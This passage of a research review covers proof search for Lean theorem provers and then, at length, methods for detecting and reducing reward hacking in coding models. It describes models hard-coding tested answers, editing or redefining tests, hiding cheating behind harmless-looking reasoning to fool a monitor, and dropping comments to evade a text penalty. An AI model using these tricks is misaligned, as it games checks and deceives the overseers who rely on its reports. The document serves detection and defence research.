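A common search rule, best-first search, expands the state whose tactics so far have the highest total log probability under the language model. It favors high-probability steps even if they bring the proof no closer to completion. George, Huang and colleagues (*LeanProgress*, 2025) added an estimate of the number of steps remaining. They ran an existing prover on many theorems, kept the shortest proof it found for each, and labeled every state in that proof with the number of steps left. Most of the proofs took only one or two steps, so they kept 1% of those with up to five steps and all of those with more than twenty. They then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict the label from the current goals and the tactics used so far.

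On states from new theorems, the model predicted the exact number of remaining steps 75.8% of the time. Without the earlier tactics, it managed 62.5%. In the search, each state s received the score

C(s) = αN(s) + (1 − α)P(s)

Here P(s) is the log probability, and N(s) is a rescaled prediction that is higher when fewer steps remain. With α = 0.2, the prover solved 45.2% of the test theorems within two minutes each, up from 41.4% with log probability alone. With α = 1, which ignores log probability, it solved only 18.5%. One possible reason is that all the training states came from successful proofs, so the model may predict that a dead end is close to completion.

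Sampling eight candidate tactics with the predictor solved 42.9% of the theorems, slightly more than sampling 32 without it, although running the predictor also takes compute. The predictor takes only text as input, so it belongs to the output-only baseline that any method using the prover's hidden states would have to beat.

In *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough*, Choudhary (2026) tried to rank proof states without labels for how far each was from a complete proof. Choudhary trained a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) on 250,814 recorded proof steps. Given a proof state and a tactic, this network predicts a vector representing the next state rather than the state's text. During search, a separate model, ByT5, proposed tactics and Lean ran them. Each valid new state scored higher the closer its vector was to the JEPA's prediction.

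Choudhary first tested whether the network could distinguish the true next state from 16 other states of the same theorem. Using a single theorem keeps the network from relying on recognizing which theorem a state belongs to, much as within-problem AUROC does for programs. The search test then allowed every method 512 tactic checks per theorem. Two of the comparison methods used the same network, one untrained and one trained with InfoNCE, an objective that rewards distinguishing the true next state from others. The results for the three networks are averages over three runs.

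| Search order | True next state found | Theorems proved, of 987 |
|---|---|---|
| ByT5's own probability | – | 308 |
| Fewest goals left | – | 304 |
| Untrained network | 7.1% | 303.7 |
| InfoNCE | 31.6% | 289.7 |
| JEPA | 50.2% | 282.3 |

Networks that were better at finding the next state helped to prove fewer theorems. The search proved 2.6 percentage points fewer theorems with the JEPA than with ByT5's own ordering (95% interval 1.6 to 3.7), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

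The two tests measure different things. Lean has already produced every state that reaches the scorer, so each one is a real result of its tactic. A high score therefore means that the result was predictable, and a tactic that changes almost nothing can have a very predictable result. A useful score for search would reflect whether the state leads to a proof. Another possible cause, Choudhary notes, is that the network trained on steps from recorded proofs but had to score states that ByT5's tactics produced, which may look different. Either way, good results on a test of hidden representations were a poor guide to their value in search.

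### Equivalent statements, unequal results

A prover that relied only on mathematical content would have the same chance of proving two equivalent statements in one attempt. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues tested this in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026), using 488 competition problems. They wrote 5 to 15 new versions of each problem, about 5,700 statements in all, with a Lean certificate that each version is equivalent to the original.

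All three provers that Olejniczak and colleagues tested did worse on a randomly chosen rewrite of a problem than on the original. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B fell from 78.4% to 71.1% on the validation half of the benchmark and from 61.7% to 59.7% on the test half. Developers use validation problems to choose between versions of a model, and the researchers attribute the larger validation drop to the prover's exposure to surface features through this process.

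The same sensitivity suggests a way to improve a prover without looking inside it, which is to spread the attempts over several versions. With N attempts divided equally among K versions, the chance of at least one proof is

1 − (1 − s(T₁))^(N/K) × … × (1 − s(T_K))^(N/K)

Suppose a prover never solves one version of a problem but solves a second version in half its attempts, and nobody knows which is which. Eight attempts at a version chosen at random will produce a proof about 50% of the time, while four attempts at each version will produce one 94% of the time.

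The actual gains were smaller. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 68.8% of the test problems when its 64 attempts at each problem were spread over eight versions from the benchmark, compared with 66.8% when all the attempts went to the original. With versions generated during the test, it solved 67.6%. On another benchmark, of algebraically transformed inequalities, generated rewrites raised its score from 37.3% to 45.5%, but on the untransformed inequalities its score fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. One of the other two provers, Goedel-Prover-SFT, gained nothing on the test problems.

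Yuan and colleagues made larger changes to 30 problems. The best prover in their study, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved six originals without solving the new version, and solved no new version without solving the original. Six of the other thirteen models each solved four originals only and two new versions only, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the new versions may also be harder. In one original, the task is to prove that the weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle. In the new version, it is to find the smallest convex set containing the points, so the proof also needs the fact that this set is the same as the set of weighted averages.

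The MathAdv study also compared proving with other ways of using mathematics. GPT-5.4 picked the most relevant theorem or method in 82.9% of multiple-choice questions and solved 64.2% of problems that asked only for an answer, but its success rate on Lean proofs was 10.6%. Failed proofs showed four recurring faults:

- The proof covers only a weaker claim or leaves out a case.
- A tactic cannot do the job, such as one for linear arithmetic applied to a question of divisibility.
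- The proof cites a lemma that does not exist.
- The same command repeats without changing the goal.

Most of these faults can be detected without reading the model's hidden states. Lean reports missing lemmas and unfinished goals, and comparing successive goals reveals loops. Codex, an agent that let GPT-5.4 search the library and respond to Lean's errors, proved 21 problems that the model had failed to prove on its own. Yuan and colleagues found that error messages helped mainly with local mistakes and did not reliably fix a bad strategy. Predicting whether a partial proof can be completed would therefore be more useful than adding another error detector.

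Kim and Yun used Lean's step-by-step feedback in training, rewarding the tactics in a failed proof differently depending on whether they came before or after its first error. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised one prover's score on a competition benchmark from 56.7% to 59.2%. Its score on a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics barely changed (19.0% against 19.1%).

The provers in these studies are far weaker than the systems behind the recent wave of proofs. Newer systems may have different weaknesses.

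### Inside the prover

LeanProgress and the JEPA are separate networks that score proof states, and neither explains how the prover chooses its tactics. Few studies examine a Lean prover's own hidden states. One of them, *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving* (Kirtania and Iyer, 2025), reports an intervention on three seven-billion-parameter provers.

They collected about 7,400 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair covered the same proof step, but only one included informal reasoning in ordinary language. At a chosen layer, they averaged the hidden states at the end of each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector, u. While the prover worked, they added 0.8u to its hidden state to push the prover towards informal reasoning.

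On miniF2F, a benchmark of 244 competition theorems, steering raised the share that Llemma proved from 26.6% to 28.1% and the share that InternLM2 proved from 28.7% to 32.4%, or about four and nine more theorems. The largest reported gain was for InternLM2.5-StepProver, from 48.2% to 66.4%, but the paper's breakdown by proof length casts doubt on it. The proofs in that breakdown add up to 128 both with and without steering. The 66.4% matches only a further column, labeled "total", which adds up to 162. If that column combines the theorems proved with and without steering, the prover proved the same number of theorems either way, though not all the same ones. On the much harder PutnamBench, steering added one theorem out of 657 for StepProver and none for InternLM2.

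Training InternLM2 further on prompts with informal reasoning worked better than steering when enough weights could change, and worse when fewer could. Putting a hint in the prompt takes even less work, but it can hurt performance. When Yuan and colleagues gave models the relevant theorem or method in words, two general-purpose models improved and two specialized provers got much worse.

Kirtania and Iyer also report that random vectors did not produce the same improvement. The experiment therefore shows at most that a direction associated with informal reasoning influences which proofs a model finds. A mechanistic account would also have to identify, for example, the components that match a goal to a useful lemma, and predict which tactic the prover would write if someone changed them. A probe could be enough to guide search if it predicted from the prover's hidden states which branches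 end in a proof, and if the search it guided solved more theorems than LeanProgress with the same computing budget.

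## Detecting shortcuts in code that passes its tests

Lean's kernel rejects a proof that leaves out a single case, but a test suite can accept a program that doesn't solve the problem:

```
def count_primes(n):
    """Return how many primes are less than n."""
    answers = {10: 4, 30: 10, 100: 25}
    return answers.get(n, 0)

assert count_primes(10) == 4
assert count_primes(30) == 10
assert count_primes(100) == 25
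```

This function looks up the three tested answers and returns 0 for every other number, including n = 50, where the right answer is 15. A shortcut passes a check without doing the intended task. Besides hard-coding the tested cases, a coding agent can delete the failing test, change the expected value, or open the test file and copy the answers. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, because training that rewards passing the tests also rewards them.

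Agents often try shortcuts. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on hard tasks nearly every frontier coding model in the study looked for the official fix instead of working one out. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven agents took them in 21% to 76% of runs.

The faulty leap-year function also passes its tests, but its bug is an honest mistake. A user who only wants working code can reject both programs for the same reason, but a developer who wants to know how a model behaves, or who plans to train it on its own successes, has to tell them apart.

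### More tests, syntax and a second reader

The obvious way to expose a hard-coded program is to run tests that the agent has never seen. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well this works on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. It tested the commercial coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Gemini CLI (Google), all running models from 2025. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, the test cases and the script that ran them, all of which it could edit. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

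They confirmed 14 outright hacks, meaning hard-coded answers or tampering with the tests. Held-out tests exposed seven of these. Three others failed even the visible tests, so nobody would have accepted them. The remaining four passed all the tests. In one, Gemini had edited the testing script, although its program was correct. The other three were on problems with faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. Only nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests, but they account for nine of the 14 hacks.

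Held-out tests also missed three programs by Claude Code that relied on a heuristic, a rule that works for many inputs but not all. For example, a program might solve small cases by trying every possibility and return 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count heuristics separately from hacks because a heuristic can be the agent's best attempt at a problem it can't solve. The three programs passed because the problem's test cases were a poor sample of the possible inputs.

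The held-out tests also raised false alarms. Of the 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Each failed only one held-out test, while a program that hard-codes its answers usually fails more.

Language models that read the code did better. Gabor and colleagues gave several models the problem and the finished program and asked whether the program was a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. This evidence is thin because the test included only 12 positive cases and people reviewed only 27 programs. Some detector had flagged nearly all of those 27, so a shortcut that fooled every detector would not be counted as a miss. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues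 note that such judges did substantially worse on real software projects in ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task description.

Some cases are hard for anyone to classify. One program in the study calculated a decimal answer and then compared it with values such as 33.4 and 3065193916293.725, so it could print each with the number of digits the tests expected. The human reviewers overruled GPT-5 when it flagged two programs that calculated the answer correctly and then adjusted the digits in this way.

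A third method uses a parser and a simple classifier instead of a language model. The parser turns the code into a syntax tree, and the classifier uses features of the tree, such as how many of the tested outputs appear in it as constants. In `count_primes`, all three tested outputs do. If the agent can edit the tests, the classifier can also compare the original test file with the final one. Restoring the original file before grading is an even simpler defense against edited tests.

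Developers can also write better held-out tests. *SpecBench* (2026) contains 30 large programming tasks, from JSON parsers to operating system kernels. Its visible tests check one feature at a time, and its held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests cover SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY separately, while a held-out query can use all three. A program that handles only the visible examples is unlikely to pass the held-out tests.

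### A planted bug in an arithmetic grader

All of these methods use only what the agent produced. The author of the small experiment where comparing two strings of text caught every cheat also wanted to know whether a probe could add anything. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, to evaluate expressions such as 25 − 12 − 18. The model wrote a group of answers for each expression, a program graded them, and training made the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The author then planted a bug in the grader so that it also accepted the result of reading every minus sign as a plus, which for 25 − 12 − 18 is 55 instead of −5.

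At first the bug had no effect, because the model never gave the wrong value on its own and training can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes gives. The author therefore made the expressions longer, put the wrong value in the prompt as the answer from "a previous attempt", and added an example that copied such a value. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the wrong value every time.

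A linear probe on the hidden states, averaged over the generated tokens, separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. Checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was 100% accurate. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because adding all the terms produces larger numbers. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe scored 0.565, too close to chance to be a useful warning.

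The next experiment was designed to produce a better-disguised shortcut. The grader now required several lines of working but did not check them. The model could therefore have written fake steps and finished with the number from the prompt, but it almost never did. The shortcut rate reached 6% once and otherwise stayed at zero, while the share of correct answers rose from 78% to 91%.

The paper concludes that probes have little to offer on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anyone can recompute the right answer, however well the model disguises a wrong one. A shortcut too subtle to detect without a probe rarely emerges, because the model has to produce it by chance before training can reinforce it.

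The argument about recomputing is sound for arithmetic, but it doesn't extend to code with partial tests, where nobody has the right output for every input. The claim that subtle shortcuts rarely emerge rests on one tiny model, one task and single training runs, as the author acknowledges. The design also favored the string comparison, which was bound to find the wrong answer because the author had to print it in the prompt to make the shortcut possible.

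### Attempts and successes

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test on code. They collected 173,561 runs in which the model Qwen3-8B worked on programming-contest problems. It had up to three turns per problem and saw the results of the visible tests after each failed turn. In some runs it could rewrite the test file, and in others the tests were read-only. Twelve hidden tests per problem helped to show whether the program was correct. GPT-5.4 read about 137,000 of the runs and decided which contained a shortcut, and simple rules labeled the rest as honest. A human reviewer agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305 runs.

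Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of labeling a run. The attempt label is positive whenever the final files contain a shortcut. The success label also requires the program to pass the visible tests and fail a hidden one.

| What the agent did | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Attempt label | Success label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded every visible case | pass | fail | yes | yes |
| Deleted one failing test, but another still failed | fail | fail | yes | no |
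| Hard-coded one case and solved the rest properly | pass | pass | yes | no |
| Wrote honest code that missed an edge case | pass | fail | no | no |

Where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained on the success label, which marks only the runs that fooled the grader, gave most attempts lower scores than honest runs. Their within-problem AUROC for attempts was between 0.13 and 0.65, compared with 0.95 or higher for detectors trained on the attempt label. Only 294 of the 11,003 training attempts with editable tests succeeded, so 97% of these attempts were negative examples under the success label. The detectors therefore learned to give a rewritten test file a low score.

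This happened whether a detector used text or hidden states. A classifier using only features of the files scored 0.246 with one label and 0.991 with the other. The choice of label affected the results far more than whether the detector used the code or the model's hidden states. When the tests were read-only, most attempts succeeded and the two labels gave similar results.

### What the hidden states added

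HackTrace's main detector reads hidden states that the model computes anyway while it writes. For each token i, it joins the states from layers 18 and 24 into one vector hᵢ, puts the numbers on a common scale, and computes

uᵢ = w·hᵢ + b

The answer's score is the average of its eight highest values of uᵢ. Averaging over all tokens could hide a shortcut that takes up one line of a long program. If eight tokens out of 600 score 5 and the rest score 0, the overall average is 0.07, while the average of the top eight is 5.

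The main text baseline has 22 features. Fifteen describe how the test file changed, and seven describe the solution, including how many of the visible inputs and outputs appear in it as constants. Jiang and colleagues also showed Qwen3-8B the problem and the final files and asked it whether the submission took a shortcut. They then added the scores from the 22 features to those from several hidden-state detectors. The table gives within-problem AUROC, and its last column gives the share of shortcuts each method catches when its threshold flags 1% of honest runs.

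| Detector | All | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 features of the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B asked about the files | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 68% |
| Hidden states | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% |
| Hidden states and 22 features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% |

On average, the features and the hidden states performed equally well, since the difference of 0.002 is well within the margin of error. Combining them helped more than you would expect from the AUROC figures. Suppose 10,000 of a million runs contain a shortcut, and each method performs as it did in the study. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, each would flag 9,900 runs without a shortcut. The features alone would catch about 7,500 shortcuts, and the combination would catch about 9,900.

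The better source depends on where the shortcut is. When the tests were editable, 98% of the shortcuts changed the test file, and comparing the two versions of the file shows this directly. Checking only whether the file had changed gave an AUROC of 0.920. The hidden-state detector, which has to infer the change from the model's activity, did slightly worse than the features.

Read-only tests can't be edited, so the fifteen features that describe the test file are the same for every run. Only the seven that describe the solution can differ, and these can be similar for honest and hard-coded programs. For example, many contest problems have YES or NO as the answer, so an honest program also contains the tested outputs as constants. The hidden states draw on much more of the program's context, and they did better here.

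The simple question to Qwen3-8B did too, with a score of 0.995. The developer knows whether the agent could edit the tests, so they could use the 22 features when editing was possible and the question when it was not. Averaged over the 239 problems in the comparison, this would give an AUROC of 0.992 without any hidden states, 0.005 below the combined detector. Asking the question takes about 36 milliseconds, compared with 8 for the combined detector. But the model takes 25 milliseconds to write a single token, so both times are tiny compared with the time needed to write a program.

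A second experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B and editable tests, was less favorable to hidden states. The 22 features scored 0.995 alone but 0.987 when combined with the hidden-state detector, which scored 0.920 alone. Nearly all of Llama's shortcuts were edits to the test file, and the combined score weights every component equally, however weak it is.

Much of the hidden states' accuracy may also come from the text. Jiang and colleagues found that 93% of the hard-coded solutions in the read-only test data mentioned the shortcut in a comment. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* describes the same weakness in probes for other behaviors. HackTrace was more robust than those probes. One version still reached 0.980 on later programs that contained none of eight telltale words and phrases, such as "hardcode" and "test case", although the hard-coded answers were still in the code.

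Another result suggests that the finished files contain nearly everything a detector needs. Jiang and colleagues fed those files back through Qwen3-8B, and a detector reading the hidden states from this second pass had an AUROC of 0.998, as good as the combined detector's. The second pass came after the model had finished writing, so its hidden states could hold only information from the problem and the files.

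### Prompts that asked for shortcuts

Qwen3-8B rarely hard-codes answers unless the prompt encourages it. The prompt told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in the read-only runs the prompt also said that printing the expected outputs counted as success. A model that hard-codes answers after such a prompt is arguably following instructions. A detector trained on these runs might have learned to recognize prompts that permit cheating rather than cheating itself.

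To test this, Jiang and colleagues ran the unchanged detectors on new problems with neutral prompts. With read-only tests, the share of runs containing a shortcut fell from 22% to 0.9%, or 37 of 4,000. At the threshold that had previously given a 1% false-alarm rate, the hidden-state detector caught 27 of the 37 and flagged about four honest runs. With editable tests, the neutral wording hardly mattered. The model took a shortcut in 19.5% of runs, almost always by changing the tests, and the detector caught 82% of those runs while flagging 3% of the honest ones.

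The detectors therefore work even when the prompt does not invite shortcuts, although 37 cases on ten problems is a small sample. The neutral tests included no text baseline, so they do not show whether hidden states still add anything when shortcuts are rare and unrequested.

### Before the answer is finished

A detector that works on half an answer could stop the model early and save the compute needed to generate the rest. Jiang and colleagues applied the hidden-state detector, without retraining, to the opening part of each run's final turn.

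| Share of the final turn written | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 100% | 0.981 | 0.997 |

With read-only tests, the early scores are low and rise as the program takes shape, as one would expect if the detector mainly recognizes code that the model has already written. The study did not record when each shortcut began, so its results can't show whether this is the case. HackTrace was compared only with another probe, which read the model's hidden states after the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully. At 75% of the turn, that probe scored 0.902 over all problems, compared with 0.949 for HackTrace. A text classifier could read the same unfinished program, and might detect the shortcut from just a line like the one that starts `answers = {10: 4`.

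In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) found that the internal signal of reward hacking is strongest at different times in different models. They trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Falcon on examples of reward hacking, ordinary instructions or a mixture, then tracked the score from a hidden-state detector as each version reasoned step by step. The score was highest early on in Llama and then fell, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late when only 5% or 10% of the training examples showed reward hacking, and was more even when the share was higher. A rule that stops generation when an early score is high might therefore work for Llama but miss most cases in Qwen.

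These curves may not show when a model starts to cheat. Wilhelm and colleagues trained the detector to tell which version of the model was running, so it could respond to any lasting difference between the two versions, even when an answer contains no shortcut. Their tasks also did not involve programs with tests. They evaluated the detector by comparing its results with GPT-4o's labels, which were based only on the answers. Because this comparison treats those labels as correct, it cannot show that the detector works better than reading the answers.

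*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a UC San Diego thesis, describes subtracting a "cheating direction" from a coding model's hidden states on 103 ImpossibleBench tasks. Doing this only while the model processed the prompt, before it wrote its first token, cut its cheating rate from 7.8% to 3.8%. The thesis takes this as a sign that the model commits to cheating mainly at that stage, which seems to conflict with the probe score of 0.565 in the arithmetic experiment.

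The two results are compatible. Everything the model writes depends on the hidden states of the prompt, so changing those states can alter a choice the model doesn't make until later. The intervention may also have weakened the model in general, since the share of tasks it solved legitimately fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. Cheating fell by only about four tasks out of 103.

### Using the detector in the reward

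Developers who can detect shortcuts can also penalize them during training. Jiang and colleagues gave each run the reward

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a hard-coded program scores 0.9 and an honest failure scores 0.1. With λ = 10, the hard-coded program earns −8 and the honest failure −1, so cheating is the worse option. With λ = 0.5, they earn 0.55 and −0.05, and a model that can't solve the problem still does better by cheating.

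The results fit this calculation. On problems with correct visible tests, 85% of the passing programs from a model trained without a penalty were shortcuts. With λ = 10, the hidden-state detector reduced this to 1.5%. When the training problems included some with wrong tests, which only shortcuts could pass, a penalty with λ = 0.5 had almost no effect during the first 120 steps.

A penalty based on text can also work. The table compares three detectors with λ = 10 on problems not used in training. Honest passes are the share of all attempts that pass the visible tests without a shortcut.

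| Penalty | Shortcuts among passes, steps 20–120 | Honest passes, steps 20–120 | Shortcuts among passes, steps 140–240 | Honest passes, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Hidden states | 1.5% | 30.8% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| 22 features of the files | 2.5% | 34.8% | 1.2% | 33.3% |
| Word frequencies | 4.7% | 29.0% | 19.8% | 14.6% |

The penalty based on the 22 features allowed slightly more cheating than the one based on hidden states, but it left more honest solutions. The word-frequency penalty failed because the model learned to avoid it. The model's shortcuts lost most of their comments, and by step 240 the word-frequency classifier scored them lower than honest programs. A hidden-state detector not used in that training still flagged 96% of these shortcuts. A classifier using only the seven features of the solution flagged 89%, since removing a comment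 doesn't remove a hard-coded answer.

Penalties can also discourage honest work. One version of the truthfulness probe scored honest programs so high that the penalty often led the model to stop submitting any. By step 360, 90% of its attempts ended with an empty solution file. Retraining the probe on more complete labels prevented this. An honest program that passes the visible tests can still be incorrect. With the stronger penalties, only about 16–17% of all attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests.

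### When hidden states are worth reading

A probe is unnecessary if a reliable check can expose the shortcut, such as recomputing a sum or restoring a test file that was edited. Hidden states become more useful when the tests are partial and the shortcut is somewhere in the solution, especially if the developer can tolerate only a few false alarms. HackTrace's combined detector was most useful under those conditions, though a fair comparison would also include a language model reading the code.

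These detectors also need the right kind of training examples. One version of HackTrace's detector, trained only on runs with editable tests, scored 0.990 on new runs of that type but 0.671 on runs with read-only tests, where the model hard-coded answers instead. The version that averages the eight highest scores reached 0.959 on the read-only runs, so such a large drop is not inevitable. But a developer who has never seen a kind of shortcut can't know in advance whether the detector will catch it.

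Hidden states can help people decide which runs to read when they don't know what to look for. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of an Anthropic safety report on its Mythos Preview model, the company used a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to reward hacking and deception. It then sampled training transcripts and shortlisted those where such a feature was in its top 1% of activity, so nobody had to describe each shortcut first. The summary does not compare this shortlist with one made by a model that reads the transcripts.

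Hidden states may also help when a model's written reasoning is misleading. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports on models rewarded both for completing coding tasks and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat, but probes on their hidden states still caught most of the cheating. However, the monitor in that comparison read only the reasoning. The programs were also available, and a hard-coded answer is visible in a program regardless of the reasoning.

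Finally, a developer who wants to know why a model takes shortcuts can't find out by reading the code it writes, but can test a possible cause by changing its hidden states. The Decoder describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. A direction in the hidden states that the researchers had labeled "desperate" became more active with each failed attempt, until Claude found a property all the test cases shared and wrote a program that worked only for those cases. Claude took such shortcuts more often when the researchers strengthened this direction, and less often when they strengthened one labeled "calm".

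## Reducing shortcuts during training

Detecting a shortcut protects the user from one bad program. A developer would rather have a model that doesn't write such programs at all, and whether it writes them depends on what training rewards.

### How training picks up a grader's flaw

Developers often train models on checkable tasks by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn more reward more likely. A widely used version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), repeats four steps:

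1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, for example 16.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward, r.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a grader gives 0.5 points for code that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests. On a hard problem, 15 honest answers compile but fail the tests, and one answer passes by a shortcut. The average reward is 0.69. Measured in standard deviations from that average, the shortcut gets an advantage of 3.9 and each honest failure gets −0.26. A correct solution would also have got 3.9, because the update depends only on the reward. If no answer takes the shortcut, all 16 earn 0.5, every advantage is zero, and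 the model learns nothing from the problem. For the same reason, the planted bug in the arithmetic grader had no effect until the model began to give the wrong value.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied a coding task with such a flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 992 programming problems. Each prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the answer defined its own function of that name, the new definition replaced the real tests:

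```
class Solution:
    def countPrimes(self, n):
        return 0

def run_tests():
    print("All tests passed")
```

This program is useless but earns full marks. The prompt never suggested the trick, and before training the model used it in fewer than one answer in a thousand. But each training step included 256 answers, so the trick still appeared about once every four steps. In all ten training runs, shortcuts eventually outnumbered correct solutions.

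### Repairs, penalties and filters

The most direct solution is to fix the grader. In this case, loading the real tests after the model's code would close the loophole, but developers can only fix flaws that someone has found.

Training on easier problems also helps, even if the flaw remains. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, all ten runs learned the shortcut when trained on the original problems, about 20% of which the model could initially solve. With an easier set, 49% of which it could initially solve, six of ten runs learned it.

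Other remedies need a detector, which can be a language model that reads the answers or a probe on the hidden states. The developer can subtract a penalty from the reward of each flagged answer. Suppose a shortcut always passes the tests and an honest attempt passes with probability p. The detector flags a share d of shortcuts and a share f of honest answers, and the penalty is w times the 3 points for passing. The average rewards are then

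shortcut: 3.5 − 3wd

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − 3wf

so honest work pays better when

p > 1 − w(d − f)

With w = 1, a detector that catches 90% of shortcuts and flags 10% of honest answers is good enough if the model can solve more than 20% of the problems. The study's detectors were weaker. Before training, the main probe caught 51% of shortcuts and flagged 10% of honest answers, so by this calculation the model would have to solve 59% of the problems. The main judge, a language model with 235 billion parameters, caught 67% and flagged 3.5%, which lowers the requirement to 36%. Qwen3-4B could solve only 20% at the start.

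Doubling the penalty would lower the requirement to 17% for the probe and remove it for the judge. But a heavy penalty can outweigh the reward for correct answers. With a double-weight penalty that rose with the probe's score, the model collapsed to giving only incorrect answers in 40% of runs.

The developer can instead drop flagged answers from the update. This avoids punishing honest answers by mistake, but it doesn't discourage shortcuts. Even with the true tests as the detector, four of ten runs learned the shortcut. The true tests flagged an answer only if it replaced the test function and its solution was wrong. Answers that replaced the function but had a correct solution stayed in the update and earned full reward, so the model could still learn to replace the tests. HackTrace's detectors had a similar problem when their training labels didn't cover unsuccessful attempts.

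### Probes against judges

In the first experiments with this loophole, in December 2025, each method had three runs. A probe-based penalty prevented the shortcut in all three, and the model learned to solve more problems than with a judge-based penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which added a medical task, reported that the best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole.

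The later experiments, with ten longer runs per method, were less encouraging. The early probe was trained on examples of this shortcut, which a developer facing an unknown flaw would not have. The later probe was trained on other kinds of deception, and the judge received a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. With a penalty based on either detector, the model still learned the shortcut in most runs. After training with the judge, it solved slightly more problems than at the start, and after training with the probe, slightly fewer. In both cases it did far worse than a model trained without the loophole.

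More capable judges generally worked better during training, even though all four had similar accuracy beforehand. The model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with the original judge. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy worked at least as well in training as real probes and judges whose accuracy beforehand was the same or higher. A detector's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training.

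They then trained another probe to detect the shortcut itself, using answers from three runs that had learned it. When they repeated those runs with this probe as a penalty, none learned the shortcut, and the probe also suppressed it in new runs. But a developer with hundreds of examples of a shortcut already knows about the loophole and can close it.

Two further tasks allow a comparison of the probe and the judge after some tuning, which included easier training problems and more sensitive detectors. In one, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The probe reduced this behavior by 22.4 percentage points and the judge by 23.2. In the other, the model could earn more by padding biographies with false details. The judge reduced this by 86.2 points and the probe by only 9. The judge therefore did at least as well on both tasks, but a probe costs much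 less to run.

These results do not show that using hidden states is better than reading the answers. Neither do HackTrace's results, since penalties based on text worked about as well as those based on hidden states. Wong and colleagues found no method that fully prevented reward hacking without reducing performance, and they say monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the training environment.

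### A direction for shortcuts

In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) used the same loophole with two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. Both models often replaced the tests from the first step, but most attempts failed because the new tests contained real checks that the model's solution did not pass. From about step 10, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. From about step 25, they went back to replacing the tests, now with versions that checked nothing.

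Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to the shortcut because solving problems without it brought too little reward. To test this, they limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the shortcut came back. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to it, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did.

Their remedy doesn't need examples of the shortcut. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations outside programming. In one pair, a support worker either tries to raise a score by closing tickets without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of sentence over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, which ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly.

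During training, each answer gets a score for how far its hidden state lies along this direction. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the group's average. If z is positive, the reward r becomes

r′ = r × (1 − α/(1 + e⁻ᶻ))

and otherwise it stays the same. The fraction 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is always above one half when z is positive. With α = 2, every answer with an above-average score therefore loses its whole reward or ends up below zero. With α = 1, it can keep up to half. This may explain why the strength of the penalty mattered so much. Phi-4-mini's shortcut rate after training was 84% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2.

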